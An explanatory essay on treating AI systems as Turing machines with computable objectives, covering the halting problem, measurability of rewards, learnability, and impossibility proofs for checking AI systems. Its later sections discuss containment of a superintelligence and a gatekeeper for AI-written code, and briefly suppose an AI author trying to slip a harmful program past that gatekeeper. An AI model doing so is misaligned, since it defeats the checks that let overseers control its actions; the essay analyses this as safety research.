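# Modelling AI systems as Turing machines with measurable objectives, and where the model fails

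## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a Turing machine?

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Alan Turing introduced it in a 1936–7 paper to define precisely what a mechanical procedure is, and computer scientists still use it as the formal definition of a program. Much of the theory of what AI can and cannot do uses this model. For example, a researcher who wants to prove that no program can check every AI system for safety usually starts by treating the AI system as a Turing machine. Often the researcher also assumes that the system has a fixed goal and that a program could compute how far the system has met it.

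The first assumption is false for every real system, and the second is doubtful for many. Real computers run out of memory, chips make errors, and language models choose their words partly at random. A proof about Turing machines can still be informative about real systems, but how much so depends on which of the false assumptions it relies on.

### The machine and what it computes

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Liesbeth De Mol's *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formally defines the machine as a quadruple (Q, Σ, s, δ), where Q is the finite set of states, Σ the finite set of symbols, s the starting state and δ the table of rules. The current state and the scanned symbol alone determine each step. For each such pair,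 δ gives a symbol to write, a direction to move (left or right) and a next state. De Mol's simplest example alternates between two states, writing 0 in one and 1 in the other and moving right each time, so on a blank tape it prints 010101 and continues forever. A machine that delivers an answer also needs a halting state, and its output is what the tape holds when it reaches that state.

Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that a Turing machine can't perform, despite its simple design. The Church–Turing thesis claims that none exists. It is not a theorem, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but rival definitions of computability from the 1930s turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Adding tapes or using a two-dimensional tape doesn't let the machine compute any more functions.

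Some programs never stop on some inputs. For example, a program might receive a whole number n and count upwards until it finds a number whose square is n. It would stop at 7 if n were 49, but it would never stop if n were 50. Such a program computes a partial computable function, which has a value for each input on which the program stops and no value for other inputs.

Since a table of rules is finite, anyone can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing used this to build a universal machine, which can imitate all the others. One region of its tape holds the rules of the machine it is imitating. It writes that machine's successive configurations in another region, looking up the right rule each time. Ordinary computers likewise store their programs in memory as data. The weights of a language model (the numbers that training adjusts) are also data, and a comparatively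 short program multiplies and adds them, so even a network with a trillion weights doesn't need a new kind of machine.

*Recursive Functions*, by Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that a universal program must compute a partial function, one that is undefined on some inputs. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the universal program computes u(i, x), the output of program i on input x. Some program, numbered j, then computes u(x, x) + 1. If the universal program always stopped, u(j, j) would have to equal u(j, j) + 1. There is no contradiction only because program j never stops on input j, which leaves u(j, j) undefined.

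### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program always stops with the right answer, as is the case for whether a given number is prime. A question is semi-decidable if some program stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop, but it is not decidable.

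Suppose a program H always stops and outputs the correct answer, "yes" or "no", to the halting question. We could then use H to build another program, D. When D receives the number of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own number. If H outputs "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D stops. If D is given its own number and stops, H must have output "yes", which would have sent D into the loop. If D doesn't stop, H must have output "no", which would have made D stop. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

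The theorem rules out a single program that handles every case, but many individual cases are easy. For example, the 010101 machine never stops, and a program without loops always does. The theorem also allows a checker that is right most of the time, or one that sometimes outputs "don't know". Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour.

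Whether a program runs *forever* is a harder question still, because it is not even semi-decidable. If it were, we could alternate steps of the program with steps of a detector that halts if and only if the program runs forever. One of the two would eventually halt, so we could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

### How undecidable a question can be

Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy. They write each question as a condition that a program can check, preceded by "there is" or "for all" steps over infinitely many cases, and count how often the two kinds alternate. A Sigma question begins with "there is" and a Pi question with "for all". The everyday examples below assume infinitely many days.

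| Level | Form | Everyday question | Question about a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-1 | there is | Will the letter ever arrive? | Does it stop on this input? |
| Pi-1 | for all | Will the roof stay dry for ever? | Does it run for ever on this input? |
| Sigma-2 | there is, for all | Will Anna one day give up smoking for good? | Does it stop on only finitely many inputs? |
| Pi-2 | for all, there is | Will there always be another bus? | Does it stop on every input? |

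A single delivery answers the question about the letter, and a single leak answers the question about the roof. No finite diary can answer the questions about Anna and the bus. Anna may relapse after ten clean years, or quit for good after a relapse. Another bus may come after a month without one, and this morning's bus may have been the last.

There is a precise mathematical difference between the levels. A program with access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers any halting question in a single step, could decide every Sigma-1 and Pi-1 question. It still could not decide whether an arbitrary program stops on every input, or whether it stops on only finitely many. Dean and Naibo's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places both problems one level above the halting problem.

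### From program to agent

An agent acts, observes what happens and acts again, whereas a Turing machine takes one input and produces one output. Theorists connect the two through a policy, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done as input and outputs its next action. Legg and Hutter (2007) use this framework in *Universal Intelligence* because they want a definition of intelligence broad enough to cover dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. After t rounds of actions a and observations o, the history is h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, and the policy π gives the next action, π(h).

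An agent is a Turing machine in the sense that the proofs require if a program computes π, the function that takes the agent's history and returns its next action. The history goes on the tape, the machine runs and halts with an action, the world responds, and the process repeats with the longer history. With a chatbot, the history is the conversation so far and the action is the next word. Legg and Hutter also give the agent a reward, which serves as an objective, because a tester cannot count on an animal or an arbitrary machine to understand instructions.

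Questions about agents can be placed in the arithmetical hierarchy. Asking whether an agent produces an action after every possible history is the same as asking whether a program halts on every input, which is a Pi-2 question. If the world is also a program, the agent and the world together form one larger program, and whether the agent will ever do a particular thing is a Sigma-1 question.

For example, suppose a machine has a single button and simulates some program T, one step per turn. If T has halted, the machine presses the button; otherwise it waits. The machine will eventually press the button if and only if T halts, so a program that could predict whether it will for every T would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Watching the machine can show that it presses the button, but not that it never will, however long it waits. "It never presses the button" is a Pi-1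 statement, and a guarantee that an AI system will never do some forbidden thing has the same form.

This machine's code is short and open to inspection, and anyone can find out whether it presses the button in the first million turns by running a copy for a million turns. The difficulty is in determining whether it ever presses the button, which depends on T. If T is the 010101 machine, the answer is no. If T goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, then answering the question would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742.

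### What the model takes for granted

Treating an AI system as a Turing machine with an objective involves several assumptions, and it helps to consider them separately.

A Turing machine carries out every step exactly as its table prescribes. In a real computer, a stray particle can flip a bit, which might make a button machine press the button while T is still running.

Neural networks are more deterministic than their reputation suggests. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a trained network with fixed weights gives, in theory, the same output for the same input. Developers deliberately add randomness to how a language model samples its next word, and settings such as "temperature" control how much. Hardware can also add unintended variation by rounding decimals slightly differently from one run to the next. Small differences can have large effects during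 training. Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the starting weights.

Treating an AI system as a Turing machine assumes that it has unlimited memory and time and that its code is fixed. A program that rewrites itself is still a Turing machine, because a universal machine handles programs as data. The fixed-code assumption does rule out changes from outside, such as a developer retraining the system during deployment.

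In the Turing machine model, the agent and the world interact only through specified channels for observations and actions, and the world can't affect the tape in any other way. But a real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world, and with enough access it could alter that hardware.

Finally, the model assumes that the agent has a fixed objective and that a program can compute how well the agent meets it. The button machine doesn't need this assumption. The halting proof doesn't involve goals, so doubts about whether AI systems have fixed goals don't affect it, though doubts about unlimited memory do.

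### Why the unlimited tape needs care

Philosophers of science call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes it as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes idealisation from approximation. In his example, a body of unit mass falls from rest through a thin medium, and its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. In the early stages, v is very nearly gt. The statement "v is about gt" is an approximation because it describes the real body inexactly. A body falling in a vacuum, where v is exactly gt, is an idealisation because it is a *different system*, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one.

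The distinction matters when someone creates the different system by letting a quantity go to infinity. Norton stretches a ball of radius 1 into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule grows, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 has the same ratio, so it is a good stand-in for long capsules. Then he stretches the ball into an ellipsoid. The shape again tends to the infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinite cylinder is therefore a poor stand-in for ellipsoids, however long they get.

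For halting, the unlimited tape is like the cylinder in the ellipsoid example. A computer with only n squares of tape has a finite number of possible configurations. If it runs for more steps than that number, it has either halted or returned to an earlier configuration, in which case it will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for every finite n, but undecidable when the tape is unlimited. Turing's theorem alone doesn't show that halting is undecidable for a laptop.

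The theorem still matters for computers with finite memory, because it assumes unlimited memory for both the checker and the program being inspected. Giving the checker unlimited memory makes the result stronger, since, as De Mol notes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, no computer anyone could build can compute what a Turing machine cannot. The result is weaker for assuming that the inspected program also has unlimited memory, because real programs belong to a class that can be checked in principle. In practice, the number of configurations doubles with every added bit of memory, so waiting for a program to repeat one is hopeless on any computer of useful size.

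The Turing machine may be a good idealisation for one question and a bad one for another. Norton observes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if one wants to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats. Philosophers disagree about whether a scientist must be able to remove an idealisation before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the standard account of this removal is too idealised, and they accept looser links between a model and its more realistic versions. With Turing machines, the removal is often practical. In a step called a relaxation, one drops a single assumption, for instance by adding coin tosses or capping the memory, and checks whether the proof still works.

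### Sloman's objection

In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, Sloman (2002) argues that most of the ideas that matter for AI have nothing to do with Turing machines. In his view, they come from the convergence of two older lines of development that led to computers, machines that automate physical processes and machines that perform abstract operations such as arithmetic. One of these ideas is the difference between ballistic and online control. Someone who throws a ball can't influence it after letting go, while someone who threads a needle keeps correcting the movement. Other ideas concern the difference between the energy and the information a machine needs, and the various kinds of autonomy and self-awareness.

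Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope of…*, object that the Turing machine model leaves out seven things: interaction, concurrency, processes that run indefinitely, real time, richer input such as sensor readings, true randomness, and a system's ability to analyse its own workings. A Turing machine receives a finite string, works in isolation and returns a finite string, much like a 1950s computer with a stack of punched cards. Petters and Jung compare it to a brick, which an architect has to understand but can't learn about arches from.

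Petters and Jung also accept that none of the seven features changes which functions a machine can compute, although they note that others have claimed otherwise for some kinds of richer input. Defenders of the impossibility proofs rely on this point. A checker with cameras, parallel processors and a permanent connection to the world still cannot solve the halting problem. A model can be good for proving limits even if it is useless for building things, just as conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines but isn't enough to design a gearbox.

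That defence works for limits on what programs can compute, but for little else. Whether a robot's arm will stop before it hits a glass depends on speeds, delays and friction, which the Turing machine model leaves out. A proof that no program can always tell whether such an arm will *ever* stop would be correct, but it wouldn't help someone who needs the arm to stop within half a second.

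## What makes an objective strictly measurable?

Anyone with a stopwatch can tell whether a robot arm stopped within half a second, but if the arm only has to stop *eventually*, no amount of watching can show that it has failed. Both goals are precise, but only the one with a deadline can always be judged from a finite amount of evidence.

A strictly measurable objective is a fixed goal with a computable score. Assuming that a system has one is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because "measurable" has at least four meanings, and a goal can be measurable in one sense but not another.

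### Four meanings of "measurable"

In everyday speech, a quantity is measurable if an instrument can show it as a number, as a counter wired to a button does for presses. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number called a reward after each action. The reward may have little to do with what anyone wants. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) assumes that an agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is questionable, since it resembles assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves.

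Computer scientists often use a stricter definition, which requires that a program can read a finite output, stop and give the exact score. "The machine presses the button within its first 100 turns" is measurable in this sense. So is any judge function, a computable test of whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Some proofs about checking AI systems use judge functions.

A system that runs forever never produces a finished output, but a program may still be able to approximate its score. Given any margin of error, the program reads a finite part of the endless history, stops, and outputs a number within that margin. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) call an objective computable if there is a program whose nth approximation is off by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

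Probability theory has the weakest requirement. A score is measurable if, for every number c, "the score is greater than c" is an event that can have a probability. The permitted events include everything settled after a finite number of turns, and anything built from those events with "not" and infinite lists joined by "and" or "or". This kind of measurability lets us speak of a policy's expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that any program can compute the score of a particular history.

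### Five goals for the button machine

The button machine waits until its program T halts, then presses the button every turn. Suppose an observer writes 1 for each press and 0 for each wait. The observer gets a number every turn, so all the goals below concern something observable.

| Goal | What a finite record can settle | Computable to any precision? | Measurable in probability theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
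| Pressed at least once | Success but not failure | No | Yes |
| Never pressed | Failure but not success | No | Yes |
| Pressed infinitely often | Neither | No | Yes |
| Discounted sum of rewards | The total, to within any chosen margin | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average of rewards | Nothing | No | Yes |

"Pressed at least once" isn't computable. Suppose a program could compute its score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, to within 1/4. Given an endless string of 0s, the program would eventually have to stop and output a number no greater than 1/4. By then it would have read only a finite number of symbols, say 1,000. If a later symbol were changed to 1, the program would still read the same 1,000 zeros and give the same output, but the correct score would be 1. The same argument works for "never pressed".

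This argument applies even to an observer with unlimited computing power who sees only the presses and waits, because the missing evidence is in the future. It doesn't use the halting problem.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes goals by what an imaginary monitor could rule out after a finite time. "Never pressed" is a safety property, meaning that the monitor will eventually detect any violation. The monitor can never confirm or rule out "pressed infinitely often", because the machine could always stop pressing or start again.

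A finite observation can't determine a long-run average either. A machine that presses a thousand times and then waits forever averages 0, while one that waits a thousand turns and then presses forever averages 1. Boker and colleagues give the example of a system that grants requests. One slow response refutes a claim that the longest response time is under some limit, but no finite observation can refute any claim about the average. The average may also never settle on one value. If a machine presses once, waits for 2 turns, presses for 4, waits for 8 and so on, the fraction of turns with a press swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Theorists therefore often use the lower limit of the averages, which is 1/3 here.

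All five goals are still measurable in the sense used in probability theory. "Pressed at least once" is an infinite "or" over turns, and "never pressed" is its negation. "Pressed infinitely often" means that for every turn there is a later turn with a press. This is the same "for all, there is" pattern that puts a question at level Pi-2 of the arithmetical hierarchy. The discounted sum and the long-run average are limits of quantities that each depend on finitely many turns, and such limits preserve measurability.

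### How discounting makes an endless score computable

A discounted sum multiplies each reward by a weight that shrinks with time. If the discount is 0.9, the total is r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.9²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward on the first step. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first n steps add at most

0.9ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.9ⁿ⁺² + … = 0.9ⁿ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

After 66 steps, the remaining rewards can change the total by at most about 0.0096. A program can therefore add up the first 66 rewards, stop, and be within 0.01 of the total, which can be as high as 10. With a discount of 0.99 it would need 917 steps, and this number grows without limit as the discount approaches 1. The rewards must also be bounded. If the reward on step n could be as large as 2ⁿ, no finite record would limit the total.

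A program can approach the score for "pressed at least once" from below by outputting 0 until it sees a press and 1 afterwards. It can approach the score for "never pressed" from above by outputting 1 until it sees a press and 0 afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the first kind of score lower semicomputable and the second upper semicomputable, and they call a score estimable if it is both. The discounted sum is estimable because the sum over the first n steps is a lower bound, and adding 10 × 0.9ⁿ to it gives an upper bound.

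Suppose the button machine earns a reward of 1 for each press. Anyone can compute its discounted score to within 0.01 by running its code for 66 turns, whatever T is. But no program can tell for every T whether the score is exactly zero, because such a program would solve the halting problem. If T halts after 1,000 steps, the score is positive but smaller than 10⁻⁴⁴.

Discounting makes the goal computable by giving distant presses almost no weight. That may be fine for a machine that should press soon, but a discounted penalty is a poor substitute for "never press" because it is tiny for violations in the distant future.

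### Can rewards express every goal?

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If it is true, we can study agents with any goal by studying agents that maximise reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several finite histories some probability. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. Rewards and discounts may depend only on the latest observation and action. Under these assumptions, a reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

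- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
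- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the axioms from completeness to continuity guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u, but calculating that might require remembering the whole history. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory by giving u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h with step t in front and r(t) is the reward for that step.

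This kind of reward can express "pressed at least once" if a press earns 1 and discounts all later rewards to 0, while a wait earns 0 and leaves later rewards undiscounted. A finite history then scores 1 if it contains a press and 0 otherwise. So a goal can fit the reward hypothesis even though no program can compute its score on endless histories.

"Pressed infinitely often" is not strictly measurable, because no score on finite histories ranks machines correctly. Suppose one did. A machine that stops pressing for good must at some point score lower than a machine that has pressed on every turn. Now consider a machine that waits until its score is lower, presses once, waits until its score is lower again, and so on. It presses infinitely often, so it should rank equal to the machine that always presses, but its score falls below that machine's again and again.

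Some very simple tasks also violate the axioms. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which an agent should choose a different action in each of two states. Suppose a machine alternates between rooms A and B and should press a button in exactly one of them, and its reward depends only on the room and the action. The total for pressing only in A plus the total for pressing only in B equals the total for pressing in both plus the total for pressing in neither, because both sums contain the same rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The task is still easy to measure, but the reward must also depend on what the machine did in the previous room.

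Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. For each condition, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no matching reward function. Their algorithm finds a matching reward function for a finite environment, or determines that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

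Goals with a side constraint can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most one parcel a day on average. Under plan A, it makes 5 deliveries a day and breaks one parcel. Under plan B, it makes 9 and breaks two, so only A is acceptable. Under plan C, it makes 5 and breaks none. If we toss a coin each day to choose between A and C, the robot averages 5 deliveries. If we toss it between B and C, the robot averages 7 deliveries and one broken parcel, which is acceptable and better, so mixing in C has reversed the ranking of A and B.

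The reward hypothesis therefore holds for a well-defined class of goals but not for others that people plausibly have. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis doesn't cover. Researchers also have alternatives to ordinary rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the expressive power of 17 ways to specify an objective.

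### Which objectives can an agent learn?

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can reliably find a good policy in an unfamiliar environment from a finite number of trials. For any margin ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

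*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It proves that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. Neither "eventually reach the exit" nor "never fall into the pit" meets this condition.

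The proof uses pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart. For example, a room might have two levers. In one version, each pull of the left lever has a small probability p of opening the exit, and each pull of the right lever has the same probability of dropping the agent into a pit forever. In the other version, the levers are swapped. An agent will eventually get out if it always pulls the correct lever, but it can only guess which one that is until something happens. After N practice pulls, the probability that it has seen anything happen is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

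A reliable algorithm therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) pulls. With δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 pulls if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no number of pulls is guaranteed to be enough. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms in such an environment with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms found good policies given enough trials, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell.

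Discounting avoids this problem. Suppose the exit is worth 1 point, the discount is 0.9 and p is one in a million. Even an agent that knows the correct lever has an expected score of about 0.00001, so an agent that learns nothing is within any reasonable margin of the best possible score.

Yang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result, that every computable objective is PAC-learnable. A program that approximates the score must stop after reading finitely many steps, so histories that share a long enough beginning must have similar scores, a property called continuity. Because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, a single cut-off works for all histories, and a program can find it by trying longer and longer cut-offs. The agent can then ignore everything after the cut-off and use a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length.

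The converse is false. Suppose an objective gives 0 to the endless string abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other string. This score isn't continuous, but an agent with finite memory in a finite environment has no chance of producing that string, so it always scores 1 and has nothing to learn.

"Learnable" here means learnable in a finite number of trials, though that number may be enormous. The general construction treats every history up to the cut-off as a separate state. With two possibilities per step and a cut-off of 66 steps, there are 2⁶⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁹) full-length histories. Much faster algorithms exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

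An agent can also learn "eventually" and "always" goals if it knows more about its environment. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) traces the negative result mainly to the agent not knowing the smallest transition probability. If the agent knew that p was at least one in a thousand, it could work out how many pulls were enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) doesn't assume this knowledge and gives only an asymptotic guarantee that the agent's policies become optimal in the long run, with no bound on how long this takes.

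### Demski's case against computable utility

If agents can't reliably learn uncomputable goals, one might conclude that a rational agent wouldn't have them. Abram Demski disagrees in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He criticises a view that he calls reductive utility, which has three premises:

1. The possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are complete physical descriptions of the universe.
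2. The agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each world.
3. A program can compute this number to any desired precision from the world's description, which may be an endless string of bits.

Demski acknowledges that the computability premise is attractive, because an agent has to use its utility function in calculations and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. But the premise rules out some simple goals. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for pressing a button, whatever day it does so, and −10 for never pressing it. This utility function is "pressed at least once" on a different scale, so no program can compute it. Anyone who thinks an agent could reasonably have this preference has to give up at least one premise.

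Demski would give up all three. In Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow", and complete worlds need not exist. An event's value must equal the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The agent only has to update these values as it learns more.

Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility is about −7.8. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so the agent should press. These calculations are easy, even though no program can compute the underlying utility function.

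A review published alongside *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* objects that the example works only because its probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random by tossing coins, and the agent presses the button if and when the program halts. This is the button machine with a random T. A program can compute the probability of any finite record of presses and waits. But the probability that the agent *ever* presses is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary precision. Demski's approach removes the uncomputable utility function, but here the agent's expectations are uncomputable instead.

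The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how much theorists still have to learn about computable ones. A defender of reductive utility could go further and argue that excluding paradoxical goals is an advantage of the view. Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. A utility function can assign values to worlds without being computable, so the button example is an objection only to the computability premise.

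Demski prefers an approach based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It requires only that an agent's expectations not be too easy to exploit through bets. He concedes that if delay has real benefits, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

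Goals of this kind may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every continuous utility function in their framework has an optimal policy, but they note that goals that depend only on the infinitely distant future often have none. A reward for delay causes the same problem. If a first press on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −1, the agent always does better by pressing a day later, but never pressing is worse than pressing on any day.

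## Why can no program check every AI system?

Suppose developers agree on what an AI system must never do and want a program to check any system before release. The button machine shows that no program can do this for every Turing machine. Researchers have proved similar results for harm to humans, for nearly every property of a program's input-output behaviour, and for goals that a judge function can express. The proofs are short, and most of the disagreement is about which real systems they apply to.

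### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider how humans might control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine a guard that blocks a program R with input D if running it would harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. The guard needs a subroutine, Harm(R, D), that always stops and correctly returns "true" or "false". They call the question this subroutine answers the harming problem.

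To prove that the harming problem is undecidable, they construct a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for T, and it has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms humans and takes a finite time.

If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches the second step and does harm; otherwise it stays in the first step forever and harms nobody. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore return "true" if and only if T halts on I. A working Harm subroutine cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The guard is impossible too, because anyone could solve the harming problem by seeing which programs it blocked.

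HaltHarm is the button machine with harm in place of the button press, so the harming problem is likewise semi-decidable.

The proof relies on three features of the Turing machine model. First, T has unlimited memory. If its memory were limited, halting would be decidable. Second, T runs in isolation, so simulating it can't hurt anyone, however long it takes. A real data centre running T for a century would use a lot of electricity, which could itself do harm. Third, harm is a definite event that a known procedure brings about. This assumption is mild because it requires no general definition of harm, only that HarmHumans counts as harmful and simulating T doesn't. The proof doesn't depend on the system's goals.

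Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a harm checker would have to simulate R, since it must predict the harm without causing it. The proof doesn't depend on this claim and rules out every method of checking, including methods that read the code without running it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) later published the proof in a journal under the same title. They added that, in the best case, we would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't follow if the checker can leave some programs undecided. A checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless will block all harmful programs, but also some harmless ones.

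### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

Many press reports presented the journal article as a proof that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers are interested in particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified a whole operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

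This reply isn't quite enough on its own, because HaltHarm is also a particular program. It is only two lines long and takes T as part of its input. No checker can tell for every input whether HaltHarm will do harm, even if the checker's designer has studied HaltHarm for years.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, like HaltHarm, could simulate any Turing machine. They also assume that its input would be the state of the world, which could include any program, and that its language would have at least one operation that harms humans. They argue that a machine for solving problems such as epidemics and poverty would need this generality. CSER responds that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people choose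 their calculations for reasons that others can often understand.

HaltHarm is hard to check because its harmful act depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. A program that simulates T and then turns on a green light can run everything that HaltHarm can, but it is plainly harmless. The ability to run any program therefore isn't dangerous in itself. Engineers can keep a system checkable by limiting either what it computes or what it can do with the results.

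Checking arbitrary programs has become a more practical concern now that AI systems write code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper's designers can't choose which programs the assistant submits, though they may have chosen their own code with care. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". This supports CSER's view as long as the programs' author is honest, but it is less reassuring if the author, human or AI, is trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper.

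Recent papers tend to draw a more limited conclusion than the press did in 2021. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites undecidability results as a reason to doubt that any general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended use, but it also says these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Rice's theorem

The method behind the harming proof works for many properties besides harm. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. It is semantic (or "extensional") if it depends only on the input-output function that the program computes (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017, *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*). "Outputs 7 when given 3" and "never outputs a swear word" are both semantic. "Has fewer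 than 100 states" isn't, because two programs of different sizes can compute the same function.

Moyen and Simonsen note that most properties of programs are undecidable, because every set of programs is a property and there are more such sets than programs to decide them. But this argument doesn't identify any of the undecidable properties, so they could all have been too strange for anyone to care about. Rice's theorem shows that they include almost every property of what a program computes.

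The proof begins with a silent program Z, which loops forever on every input and never produces an output. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) uses the same starting point. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that Z lacks it. Since P is non-trivial, some program Q has it. For any program T, we can now build a program S that does the following with an input x:

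1. Set x aside and run T.
2. If T halts, run Q on x and return Q's output.

If T halts, S computes the same function as Q, so it has property P. If T never halts, S never produces an output, so it computes the same function as Z and lacks P. A program that could decide whether S has P would therefore decide whether T halts, which is impossible.

Suppose instead that Z has P. We choose a Q that lacks P and build S in the same way. Then S has P if and only if T never halts, so deciding P would again solve the halting problem. Since Z either has P or lacks it, P is undecidable.

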